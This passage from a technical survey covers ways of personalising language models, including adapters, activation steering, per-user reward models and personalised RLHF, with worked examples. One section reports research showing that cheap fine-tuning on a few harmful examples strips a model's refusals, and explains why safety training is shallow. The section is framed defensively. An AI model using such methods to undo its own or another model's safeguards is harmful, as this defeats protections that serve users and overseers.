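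**Changing or mixing the data.** The developer can turn the user's texts into instruction-response pairs. For example, another language model can read a nurse's handover note and write a request that the note would answer, such as "Write a handover note for a patient with stable blood sugar." The adapter then learns to write like the nurse when someone asks for a note. This keeps the conversation format, but it doesn't teach the model how he likes things explained. The developer can also mix in general instructions with good responses, which are the same for every user. If half the examples are general, training takes about twice as long.

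**Limiting the update.** A low rank, a small learning rate and few training steps all restrict how far the model can move. The developer can also add a penalty like the one in RLHF, giving a total loss of

$$L = L_{\text{user}} + \lambda L_{\text{general}} + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here *L* with the subscript "user" is the loss on the nurse's data, the general loss covers the shared examples, and the last term is the divergence from the original model. Larger values of λ and β allow less personalisation. After training, the developer can weaken the adapter by using *W* + *sBA* with *s* below 1, and setting *s* to 0 restores the original model.

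Even well-trained user-specific weights can conflict with a direct request. The nurse may usually write informally but want a formal letter today. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) addresses this with a user-specific prefix on a frozen model, designed to let the developer balance it against the requested style.

### Losing refusals through harmless training

Models also learn during training to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets also made models comply with more harmful requests, although the effect was smaller.

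This matters more for personalisation, since a user's history will rarely include examples of an assistant refusing something. Training on that history teaches the model to comply or to continue text, and nothing in the loss preserves its refusals. Freezing the original weights doesn't protect them, because the adapter still changes the model's output.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is now an old model, and later work better explains why fine-tuning can weaken safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. A model that starts with "I can't help" usually continues to refuse, so a small change to the probabilities of the first tokens can turn a refusal into an answer. They kept more of the model's safety by penalising changes to these tokens more heavily during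 fine-tuning.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute much of the loss of safety to poor training settings. By choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps, they cut unsafe responses from 16 per cent to about 5 per cent while keeping performance on the intended task. They counted unsafe responses by matching keywords, which is a rough method.

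These remedies are easier to apply to one model than to a million adapters. A developer can test a shared model thoroughly before release, but each new adapter creates a slightly different model. If training weakened refusals in 1 per cent of adapters, 10,000 of a million users would have a less safe assistant. Each adapter therefore needs at least a short automatic test on requests that the model should refuse, and the system can use the original model if the adapter fails.

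### Activation steering

Activation steering changes the model's internal vectors while it writes and leaves its weights alone. At a chosen layer, the system adds a fixed vector *v* to the hidden state *h*, the list of numbers that represents the text at that point:

$$h' = h + a\,v$$

The number *a* sets the strength. To find a vector for short answers, a developer can run the model on many short answers and many long ones, average the hidden states for each set, and subtract the long average from the short one. Adding the result pushes the model towards shorter answers. One vector of 4,096 numbers is enough, and many users can share it with different values of *a*.

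Sui and colleagues combine a similar idea with shared adapters in a system called LINEUP. It uses the nurse's history and question to select from a bank of adapter parts learned from other users. It then replaces the single steering vector with *Vc*, where *V* is a shared matrix for each layer and *c* is a list of eight numbers for the nurse. Only those eight numbers need training when he joins, compared with 4.2 million for an OPPU adapter.

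LINEUP had the best average score on all 12 measures across six LaMP tasks, against methods including OPPU, Per-Pcs and Profile-to-PEFT. On product ratings, its root mean squared error was 11.4 per cent lower than the next best method's. But the shared parts may account for much of this performance. In a separate analysis of two classification tasks, Sui and colleagues estimated how much a user's history could help correct the model on new questions. An eight-dimensional space in each layer kept only about a third of that benefit.

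A fixed steering vector also pushes every response in the same direction. If the nurse's vector makes answers shorter, it will shorten his letter to his manager too, unless the system reduces *a* for that request. Sui and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary adapters. When they strengthened individual directions in a user's adapter, the effect on the model's errors varied greatly between questions from the same person. LINEUP therefore chooses its shared parts again for each question, but the nurse's eight numbers stay the same.

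## Learning what each user prefers from comparisons

A developer can train a user-specific reward model on the nurse's choices between answers instead of training the language model on his notes. A new user may make only five or ten such choices, far too few to train a reward model from scratch, so practical methods train on other users' choices first. Developers also have to record who made each choice, because pooling everyone's choices without that record causes a problem that more data cannot fix.

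### Why pooling fails

Suppose the assistant can answer the insulin question with a single sentence (answer A) or with the same sentence followed by an explanation of the mechanism (answer B). Of the people who ask, 60 per cent are like the nurse. They value A at 1 and B almost as much, at 0.9, because they can stop reading B after its first sentence. The other 40 per cent are like the student and value A at 0 and B at 1.

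If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. But the average values are

$$A:\; 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6, \qquad B:\; 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.94$$

Giving everyone B would be slightly worse for the nurse's group and much better for the student's group, but the comparisons don't record how strongly each group prefers its answer. A reward model trained on the pooled choices scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the policy starts by giving each answer half of the time, optimising this reward with β = 0.25 raises A's share to about 84 per cent. The average value to users then falls from 0.77 to 0.66.

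Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the general form of this problem. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who is judging. They proved that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by adding up the shares of people who prefer it to each of its rivals.

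The loss function shows why. Suppose the dataset compares every pair of answers equally often, and let *p*ᵢⱼ be the share of people who prefer answer *i* to answer *j*. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero gives, for every answer *i*,

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

The right-hand side is the answer's Borda score. The left-hand side increases with the answer's reward, so ranking answers by reward must give the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

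Borda count is a majority vote when there are two answers, but with more, the result depends on which other answers people compared. Suppose the developer adds answer C, which explains the mechanism without the opening sentence. The nurse's group likes C least, and the student's group ranks it between B and A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
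| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B now gets the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The pooled model reaches the better answer here only because of what else was in the dataset.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution can show the developer that people disagree. However, as Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this approach doesn't model individual users, so the developer can't use it to predict which answer the nurse would want.

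In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use a game to illustrate the benefit of knowing the user. A player picks one of two answers and then meets a randomly chosen user, who either likes the answer or doesn't. If 51 per cent of users prefer one answer, always picking it disappoints the other 49 per cent, while picking at random disappoints everyone about half the time. A player who meets the user before picking does at least as well, and does better whenever users' preferences differ. If users all agree, though, a model that distinguishes between them will generally need more data to be as accurate as one that doesn't.

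### What one comparison per person cannot show

Recording who made each choice doesn't help much if each person made only one. Suppose 1,000 people compare a short answer with a long one, another 1,000 compare a plainly worded answer with a technical one, and both groups split evenly. People who like short answers might all like plain wording, or might all dislike it, or the two preferences might be unrelated. The data would be the same in all three cases, so the system couldn't use a user's preference for short answers to predict which wording they would like.

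If the same 1,000 people make both comparisons, the data can show whether the preferences for short and plain answers are related. Suppose half choose the short answer in one comparison and half choose the plain answer in the other. About 500 people would choose both if the preferences go together, 250 if they are unrelated, and none if they are opposed.

One comparison per person also can't distinguish disagreement between people from indecision. A 60/40 split might mean that 60 per cent of people always choose A, or that everybody chooses A six times out of ten, in which case there is nothing to personalise.

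A result from Barreto and colleagues seems at first to recommend the opposite. They calculate how far a model's loss on the training data can be from its loss on the whole population, when *m* people each make *n* comparisons. Ignoring smaller terms, their bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

Here *V*<sub>within</sub> measures how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, and *V*<sub>between</sub> measures how much the average loss varies from person to person. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a different person. If the two variances are equal, 100 people with ten comparisons each give a bound about 2.3 times as large as 1,000 people with one each.

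The bound shows how well a sample, which may include the same person more than once, represents the population for a model the developer already has. It doesn't guarantee that the sample contains enough information to find a good personal model, which is the problem in the wording example. A developer therefore needs many people and several comparisons from each. Thousands of comparisons from a few annotators would show those annotators' tastes in detail but leave the developer uncertain about everyone else.

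### Weighted shared features

One way to learn from other users is to assume that everyone judges answers by the same qualities but gives those qualities different weights. A network turns each prompt and response into a short list of numbers, called features and written φ. Each user *u* has a list of weights **w** of the same length, and the reward is the weighted sum:

$$r(x, y, u) = \mathbf{w}_u \cdot \boldsymbol{\phi}(x, y)$$

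Suppose each answer has two features, brevity and depth. The one-sentence answer about insulin has features (0.9, 0.2), and the detailed answer has (0.3, 0.8). The nurse's weights are (2, 0.5) and the student's are (0.5, 2).

| Weights | Score of the short answer | Score of the detailed answer | Probability of choosing the short one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse (2, 0.5) | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Student (0.5, 2) | 0.85 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
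| Average (1.25, 1.25) | 1.375 | 1.375 | 0.50 |

The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference in scores into the probabilities. This difference is 0.9 for both the nurse and the student, but in opposite directions. A model that averages their weights predicts no preference, although each has a clear one.

Several groups arrived at this design at about the same time, in PReF (*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*), Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model, and LoRe (2025). In PReF, the developer first arranges the training data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. The standard technique of singular value decomposition then approximates this table with a few numbers per user and a few per pair. These become the starting values for the weights and features, and further training adjusts both to predict the users' choices.

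The starting values matter because the weights and features multiply each other, so training from random values can settle on a poor solution. The solution is also not unique, because doubling the brevity feature and halving every user's brevity weight leaves all the predictions the same. PReF penalises large weights to keep the scale under control, but a learned feature can still be a mixture of qualities with no simple name. In a test with simulated users, GPT-4 labelled the main features, and labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" resembled preferences the researchers had built into the data.

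When a new user joins, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution and takes very little computation. PReF also chooses which answers to compare. It tracks how uncertain each combination of weights still is, and generates two answers that differ mostly along the most uncertain combination. If the nurse has already shown that he likes short answers, the next question might offer him two short answers, one formal and one casual. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

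According to PReF's abstract, 10 responses are enough to infer a user's reward, but its test with real people used 15. In that test, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. The system learned from the first 15 comparisons, and in the last 15, the volunteers chose between a personalised answer and GPT-4o's default one. The personalised answers won 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 57 to 77 per cent). This is encouraging, particularly since the features came from simulated users. But the test compared personalised answers only with default ones, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from fitting each volunteer and how much from revisions that anybody would have liked.

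Barreto and colleagues tested their model on a much larger set of simulated users. They defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length and number of adverbs. Each user liked or disliked each property, which allows 8,192 possible users. The model received only the users' choices and had to learn its own features. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70 per cent of their other choices correctly.

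The paper also tested refitting only the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to each user, which takes less compute but did no better than the pooled model. The pooled model's features were learned without information about who made each choice and had apparently lost the differences between users, so fitting personal weights afterwards could not recover them. The developer therefore needs user IDs from the start of training.

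In a more realistic experiment, Barreto and colleagues replaced the simulated users with existing reward models, each trained on judgements from a different group of people. They left out one reward model at a time and treated it as a new user who supplied 50 comparisons. Their model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. However, to make room for personalisation, they had kept only the examples on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority.

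Weighted features work well for a new user who differs from others only in how much they care about familiar qualities, but they fail when the user cares about something that no feature measures. Suppose a user wants explanations without metaphors. If two answers both have the features (0.9, 0.2) but only one uses metaphors, they get the same score whatever weights the system gives this user. More comparisons from this user won't help, so the developer has to retrain the features on data from people who share the preference.

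Adding features is possible but makes the weights harder to learn. With 40 comparisons per user, PReF gained little from having more than six.

A weighted sum also makes it easy to add hand-designed features, such as the measures of safety and factual accuracy that Barreto and colleagues suggest. A developer could give accuracy the same large weight for everyone, so that a student who keeps choosing explanations that match her misconception would not reduce that weight.

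### Learning where to start

Even a model with only a handful of weights can overfit. Suppose the nurse has made two comparisons and chose the shorter answer both times, but that answer was also the more formal one. He may prefer brevity, formality or a mixture of the two, and his data alone give no good reason to favour one explanation.

Meta reward modelling, Cai and colleagues' method, limits this by starting everyone from weights that adapt well and moving only a short way. In the two-feature example, suppose the starting weights are (1.25, 1.25) and the nurse chooses the short answer. The difference between the two answers' features is (0.6, −0.6). A gradient step moves the weights in proportion to that difference and to how surprising the choice was:

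$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{w}_0 + \alpha\,(1 - P)\,\big(\boldsymbol{\phi}_{\text{chosen}} - \boldsymbol{\phi}_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

With a step size α of 1 and a predicted probability *P* of 0.5, the new weights are (1.55, 0.95). The model now predicts that he would choose the short answer 59 per cent of the time. One choice has shifted the prediction moderately, and the starting weights determine the model's default predictions for everything he hasn't yet judged.

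Cai and colleagues tested this on real people's choices, using 1,287 people from PRISM, with about six conversations each, and 40 annotators from Reddit TL;DR. Half of the people in each dataset were new to the model. The model adapted to the new PRISM users from half of their conversations and to the new Reddit annotators from 50 comparisons each.

| Model | New PRISM users | New Reddit annotators |
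|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta reward modelling, same text vectors | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta reward modelling, newer text vectors | 65.2% | 69.6% |

All these models score vectors that an existing reward model computes from the text. Meta reward modelling got its best results with a newer version of that reward model, so part of its advantage came from better vectors. With the same vectors as the other models, it beat the pooled model by only 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit.

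The results also show overfitting. LoRe learns each user's weights without a starting point designed for quick adaptation. It did worse than a model with no personalisation on PRISM, where people supplied little data, but beat the pooled model on Reddit, where there was more data per person. When Cai and colleagues removed the meta-learning from their own method, its accuracy on new PRISM users fell to 63.1 per cent.

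Giving extra weight to badly predicted users during training helped only slightly. For the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users, accuracy was 37.9 per cent with the extra weight and 37.2 without it, both below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some of these users may have scored badly by chance, since the group was selected for its low scores and those scores were based on few test comparisons. Others may have had tastes that the two shared reward functions used in these tests could not express.

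### Prototypes and groups

Another way to limit overfitting is to describe each user as a mixture of a few typical users, or prototypes. PAL (2024) gives each prototype a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. A user's ideal point is a weighted average of these points, and answers closer to it score higher.

Suppose one prototype's ideal answer lies at (0.9, 0.2) on the scales of brevity and depth, and another's at (0.3, 0.8). A new user who is 70 per cent the first prototype and 30 per cent the second has an ideal answer at (0.72, 0.38). The one-sentence answer is 0.25 away from that point and the detailed answer is 0.59 away, so the model predicts this user would choose the one-sentence answer. A medium-length answer at (0.72, 0.38) would score higher than either.

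An ideal point can represent a user who wants a paragraph and dislikes both a sentence and a page, which a weighted sum of the same two features, brevity and depth, cannot do. In this example, each cut adds as much brevity as it removes depth. The weighted sum therefore rises with every cut if the user gives brevity more weight than depth, and falls if they give it less, so the medium-length answer never scores higher than both of the others. The disadvantage is that an ideal point built as a mixture of prototypes always lies between them. A user who wants even shorter answers than the first prototype represents gets an ideal point set for longer answers than they want, however much data they supply.

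PAL suits a population with a few recognisable kinds of taste, but it has done poorly in other researchers' tests. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues measured 61.4 per cent accuracy for new users, nearly three points below the pooled model. PAL was also well behind in the tests of PReF, which used simulated users with many combinations of traits.

The simplest approach assigns each user to one group and trains a separate reward model for each group. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, split 21 Reddit TL;DR annotators into two groups this way. The group models predicted 53.2 and 52.7 per cent of choices correctly, against 52.1 per cent for a single model trained on all the annotators. These differences are small and come with no estimate of random error, so they are very weak evidence that the groups had different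 preferences.

### A user vector that the model infers

The designs described so far fit some numbers to each new user. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a network to infer them instead. This network, the encoder, reads a set of the nurse's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a vector *z*. The reward model then takes *z* as an extra input along with the prompt and response. Because the encoder has learned from many users how choices relate to tastes, a new user needs no fitting at all. (P-RLHF also learns user vectors, but it trains the policy with them.)

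As Kim and Kim explain, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected} \mid x, z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where *D*ᵤ is the set of comparisons by user *u* and *q* is the encoder's distribution. The first term rewards *z* for helping to predict the user's choices. The second keeps the distribution close to a standard normal distribution, which discourages the encoder from memorising each user. The β here is separate from the one in RLHF.

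The reward model can learn to use *z* in any way, so VPL can represent preferences that a weighted sum cannot. But it can also learn to ignore *z*, because it already receives the full text of both answers and can predict many choices from general quality alone. If *z* is noisy early in training, ignoring it barely worsens the predictions, and the encoder can then reduce the penalty to zero by giving every user the same distribution. This failure, called posterior collapse, turns VPL into an ordinary pooled reward model.

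Kim and Kim found this collapse in several of their experiments. In the hardest experiment, each simulated user chose between responses based on one of four qualities: helpfulness, honesty, following instructions or truthfulness. VPL's user vectors collapsed at every value of β they tried. With a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B, VPL correctly predicted 57.0 per cent of choices, compared with 57.1 per cent for the pooled model.

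Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), uses an imaginary opposite for each user. They take all of the nurse's comparisons and exchange the chosen and rejected answers, which describes someone with exactly reversed tastes. In experiments where VPL worked, the mean of the encoder's distribution for this opposite user was roughly the original with its signs reversed. When VPL collapsed, the two were the same. SPL therefore adds a loss that includes the term

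$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

where μ and μ with the subscript "swap" are the means for the user and the opposite user. The term is 1 when both point in the same direction and 0 when they point in opposite directions, so the encoder can no longer minimise its loss by giving everyone the same vector. SPL also lets the distribution take more complex shapes, and lets the reward model rely on *z* more when it carries a clear signal.

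On the data with four kinds of user, SPL raised accuracy to 61.6 per cent and its user vectors did not collapse. On the data with only two kinds, who cared about helpfulness or honesty, SPL scored 63.3 per cent and the pooled model 62.3. VPL did not collapse in that second test, since nearly 90 per cent of the numbers in its user vector varied between users, but its accuracy was only 62.4 per cent. Because a user vector can vary without being useful, a developer should check that predictions get worse when another user's vector replaces the right one.

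VPL also gains little from additional data. In PReF's tests with simulated users, VPL scored 78 after five comparisons from a new user and 80 after 20, while PReF rose from 77 to 85. An inferred vector is therefore most useful when a user has made a few comparisons and the system has to adapt immediately.

### Test-time training

An even simpler method is to put the nurse's comparisons in the reward model's prompt, with the chosen and rejected answers labelled, and rely on in-context learning. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether reward models trained to work this way use the labels. They started with correct predictions and swapped the labels in the user's earlier comparisons, keeping only cases where the swap reversed the right answer. A model that used the labels correctly would change its prediction every time, but on average the models changed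 only 14 per cent of their predictions.

The models did use the examples in some way. On one dataset, including them raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on its training data from 48 to 97 per cent, but its accuracy on new questions was only 53 per cent. It had probably learned shortcuts, such as associating particular earlier questions with particular users. Adding an instruction to attend to the labels didn't reliably help.

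Wang and colleagues' method, P-TTT, writes the comparisons into the reward model's weights. "Test-time training" means that a model continues to adjust some of its weights while people are using it. P-TTT first computes a vector **k** for each complete answer. For every comparison, it then changes a matrix *W* inside the model as follows:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, \mathbf{v}\,(\mathbf{k}_{\text{chosen}} - \mathbf{k}_{\text{rejected}})^{\top}$$

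Here **v** is a direction associated with higher reward in the model, and η sets the size of the change. When the model later scores a new answer with vector **k**, that layer's output changes by η**v** times the dot product of **k** and the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors. This raises the reward for answers that resemble the chosen one and lowers it for answers that resemble the rejected one.

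Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the two-feature example shows the effect. The nurse chose (0.9, 0.2) over (0.3, 0.8), a difference of (0.6, −0.6). A new short answer at (0.8, 0.3) has a dot product of 0.30 with that difference, so its score rises. A new long answer at (0.2, 0.9) has a dot product of −0.42, so its score falls. Exchanging the labels reverses both signs, so the scores depend on which answer the nurse chose. P-TTT changed 78 per cent of its predictions in the same test of reversed labels.

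The update is a direct calculation, so the system doesn't have to fine-tune the model for each user. It can also leave the comparisons out of the prompt once they are in the weights, which made P-TTT about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as in-context learning.

Each simulated user supplied four comparisons. These are the results for a reward model built on Qwen2.5-0.5B:

| Simulated users | Pooled model | Comparisons in the prompt | P-TTT |
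|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds, by preferred quality | 49.9% | 53.3% | 75.4% |
| Four kinds, by preferred quality | 58.4% | 60.5% | 64.0% |
| 100 known and 20 new PersonalLLM users | 48.8% | 51.1% | 61.3% |

These gains are large, but the tests were favourable. Every user followed a fixed rule, and in the first two datasets the same kinds of user appeared in training and testing. The models were also small, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights, and larger ones might make better use of labels in a prompt. The scores cannot be compared directly with Kim and Kim's, although both studies used data with the same two kinds of user. The pooled model scored about 50 per cent in these tests and 62 per cent in Kim and Kim's, which suggests that the two groups prepared the data differently.

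P-TTT suits a service where users' comparisons arrive continually and the developer controls the reward model's weights. It is probably vulnerable to noisy labels, because a careless click changes the weights as much as a considered choice does. With only four comparisons, a single wrong label can cancel out a correct one. Tests with simulated users who never misclick don't measure this weakness.

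### Written criteria

The nurse can't inspect a list of weights or a user vector, so he can't tell the system that it has misunderstood him. He can if the reward model explains its judgement in words. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read some of a user's earlier choices and describe what that user probably wants in the current situation. The model then writes weighted criteria and scores each answer against them.

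For the insulin question, the model might write that the nurse is busy and needs a quick answer, and give brevity a weight of 0.6, accuracy 0.3 and tone 0.1. If the one-sentence answer scores 9, 8 and 7 on these criteria, its total is 8.5. A detailed answer that scores 4, 9 and 7 gets 5.8. When the nurse is preparing to teach new staff, the model can write different criteria and give depth the largest weight. A fixed set of weights or a single user vector wouldn't adjust in this way unless the rest of the reward model learned to do so.

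Training has three stages. First, the researchers filter out poor examples of such reasoning written by OpenAI's o3, and the model learns to imitate the rest. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for ranking the chosen answer higher and, with half as much weight, for criteria that cover the user's stated preferences. Another language model judges this coverage. The last stage adds increasingly difficult pairs of answers.

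Zhang, Lin and colleagues also let the model write several sets of criteria for each judgement and average the scores, because any single guess about the user may be wrong. They sort users into 50 prototypes and can add scores that use the preferences of similar people. The tests used real users' choices from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. An earlier project had selected these users because their data was difficult and offered a lot of room for personalisation. All the models here are based on Llama-3.1-8B:

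| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one set of criteria | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| With 16 sets for the user and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| With 16 sets for the user and 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| With 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Judging by similar users' criteria alone was worse than using the pooled model. Adding criteria from a few similar users to the user's own improved the results, but adding too many cancelled out the benefit. People in the same group evidently differ enough that their preferences can only supplement the user's own.

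The gains over the pooled model, between 2 and 9 points, are larger than those of meta reward modelling, but the selected users were probably easier to improve on than typical ones. P-GenRM also needs much more computation for each judgement, since it generates 24 separate evaluations in its best setting. This may be acceptable when a developer uses it to create training data, but it is a lot of computation for scoring many candidate answers while a user waits.

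Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested how well P-GenRM ranked answers from six language models for users with little history. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.64 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.52 for the untrained Llama model and 0.62 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. Three other language models produced the reference rankings, so the test measured agreement between models rather than whether new users would have liked the answers.

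Readable criteria can also be misleading. The model might write that the nurse values "practical relevance" when he just picks the shorter answer. If he corrects the criteria, the developer still needs to check that the scores change to match.

### Matching the design to the data

The amount and kind of data usually narrow the choice of method. A developer with only a handful of comparisons from each user has to rely heavily on what users have in common, but can model more of each user's individual preferences with hundreds.

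| Situation | Design to try | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Several people have judged the same pairs, and new users will answer 5 to 20 questions | Weighted shared features, with questions chosen to reduce uncertainty | Some users' choices stay unpredictable however many they make |
| There are many users with very few comparisons | Weighted features with a meta-learned start | The personal model does worse than the pooled one on choices it hasn't seen |
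| Users fall into a few known types | Prototypes | Some users' ideals lie outside every mixture |
| The system must adapt at once, with no fitting | An inferred user vector, trained with SPL's swap loss | Another user's vector gives equally good predictions |
| Comparisons arrive continually, and the developer controls the weights | P-TTT | Predictions change sharply after one careless choice |
| Users need to read and correct what the system has inferred | Written criteria | Editing the criteria leaves the scores unchanged |

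In each case the developer should hold back some of every user's comparisons and use them to test the personal model against the pooled one. Two or three held-back choices are weak evidence about a single user, so the developer has to combine the results from many users with similar amounts of data. If personal models start to beat the pooled model only after 20 comparisons, for example, the nurse should get the pooled model's scores until he has made that many.

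## Making the model's answers follow a user's preferences

A user-specific reward model may correctly predict that the student would choose the detailed answer about insulin, but its scores don't change what she reads until the developer uses them, either to train the policy further or to guide it while it answers. In both cases, earlier training has already pushed the policy towards one way of answering, which can be hard to reverse.

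### Reversing a shared preference

The best policy under the RLHF objective has the same form for one user as for everybody, with the user's reward *r*ᵤ in place of the shared one:

$$\pi_u(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r_u(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

For two possible answers, this gives the odds of the long one against the short one:

$$\frac{\pi_u(\text{long})}{\pi_u(\text{short})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})}\,\exp\Big(\frac{r_u(\text{long}) - r_u(\text{short})}{\beta}\Big)$$

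Suppose the people who judged answers for the shared model liked brevity, so it now gives the short answer with probability 0.98 and the long one with probability 0.02. The odds against the long answer are 49 to 1. With β = 1, the two answers become equally likely only if the student's reward for the long answer is higher by log 49, or about 3.9. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a student with that difference in reward would choose the long answer 98 per cent of the time.

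Her actual preference is much milder. In the example with brevity and depth, her reward was 0.9 higher for the long answer, so she would choose it in 71 per cent of comparisons, but the optimal policy would give it to her only about 5 per cent of the time.

That figure rises to 43 per cent when β is 0.25 and to 99 per cent when β is 0.1. But a small β amplifies errors in her reward. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the answer's odds rise by a factor of 2.7 with β = 1 and about 22,000 with β = 0.1.

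The developer could instead start from the instruction-tuned model, before the shared preference training. If that model gives each answer half the time, β = 1 is enough to give her the long answer 71 per cent of the time. But her model would also lack whatever else the shared training taught, such as when to refuse.

### One policy with a vector for each user

The reweighting formula describes the best policy for one user, but training a separate policy for everyone would take a lot of computation. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, train a single policy along with a small set of vectors for each user. Their method, P-RLHF, gives the model these vectors first, as a soft prompt, then any written profile, then the prompt. Each user's vectors are the sum of a shared part and a personal offset. In another version, each user has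 weights for combining a few shared sets of vectors.

The training loss is a personalised form of DPO. For a comparison in which user *u* chose answer *y*₁ over *y*₂, let

$$\Delta_u = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

and let Δ₀ be the same quantity with the generic vectors in place of the user's own. The loss is

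$$L = -\alpha \log \sigma(\Delta_u) - (1-\alpha)\log \sigma(\Delta_0)$$

Each comparison therefore trains the policy both for the person who made it and for an unknown user. The main experiments weighted the two terms equally (α = 0.5). Without the generic term, accuracy for known users rose from 91.0 to 93.5 per cent, but accuracy for new users fluctuated widely during training.

Li and colleagues simulated user preferences by taking the ten most active annotators in the Reddit TL;DR dataset and replacing their choices with simple rules, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. For the three who preferred shorter summaries, ordinary DPO ranked only 25 per cent of pairs correctly, while personalised DPO ranked 94 per cent. For annotators who were not in the training data, both methods ranked about 55 per cent of pairs correctly.

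In a test on the six simulated users of P-SOUPS, GPT-4 rated the personalised policy's answers above those of ordinary DPO 91 per cent of the time. The policy even won 70 per cent of comparisons with the original model when that model's prompt included the user's true preference. But each of these users had supplied between 8,000 and 9,400 comparisons, far more than the nurse will ever supply.

Li and colleagues also trained on PRISM, which contains data from real users. GPT-4o judged the new answers in the role of each user, and the users themselves did not see them. The personalised policies won 62 to 66 per cent of comparisons with ordinary DPO, although both had the same written information about the user. The test covered just 20 people and 76 prompts, and a tie counted as a win for both sides.

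P-RLHF needs one training run, and the user vectors add little computation to it. Answering takes hardly more computation than usual, since the prompt is only slightly longer. For a nurse who joins later, the model uses the generic vectors and his written profile, if he has one, until the developer trains an offset for him.

### Learning to adapt from a few choices

*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) avoids training for each new user by putting the user's comparisons in the prompt. Models often make poor use of such examples, so FSPO trains the policy to use them. At each training step, the system picks a user, puts four or eight of that person's comparisons in the prompt, and applies a preference loss to another of their comparisons. Over many users, the policy learns to infer a person's tastes from a few choices.

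The loss can be DPO or IPO, a variant that trains the policy toward a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one. The developer can also train the policy to write a short description of the user before it answers.

All the training users were synthetic. Singh and colleagues generated over a million comparisons and found that brief descriptions of users led to contradictory judgements. If a description didn't mention diet, the simulated user might prefer vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. They therefore had GPT-4o add a detail whenever a description left a choice open. In a check, this reduced the entropy of repeated judgements from 0.64 to 0.13, where a coin toss would give 0.69.

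**Simulated users.** The researchers trained the small model Llama 3.2 3B and compared its answers with those of the original version. With eight comparisons in the prompt, FSPO won 82.6 per cent of the time for new synthetic users, or 90.3 per cent if it also wrote a description of the user. Ordinary IPO training won 72.4 per cent of the time. This means that much of the improvement didn't depend on the user. With four comparisons, FSPO won 72.1 per cent of the time, no better than ordinary IPO.

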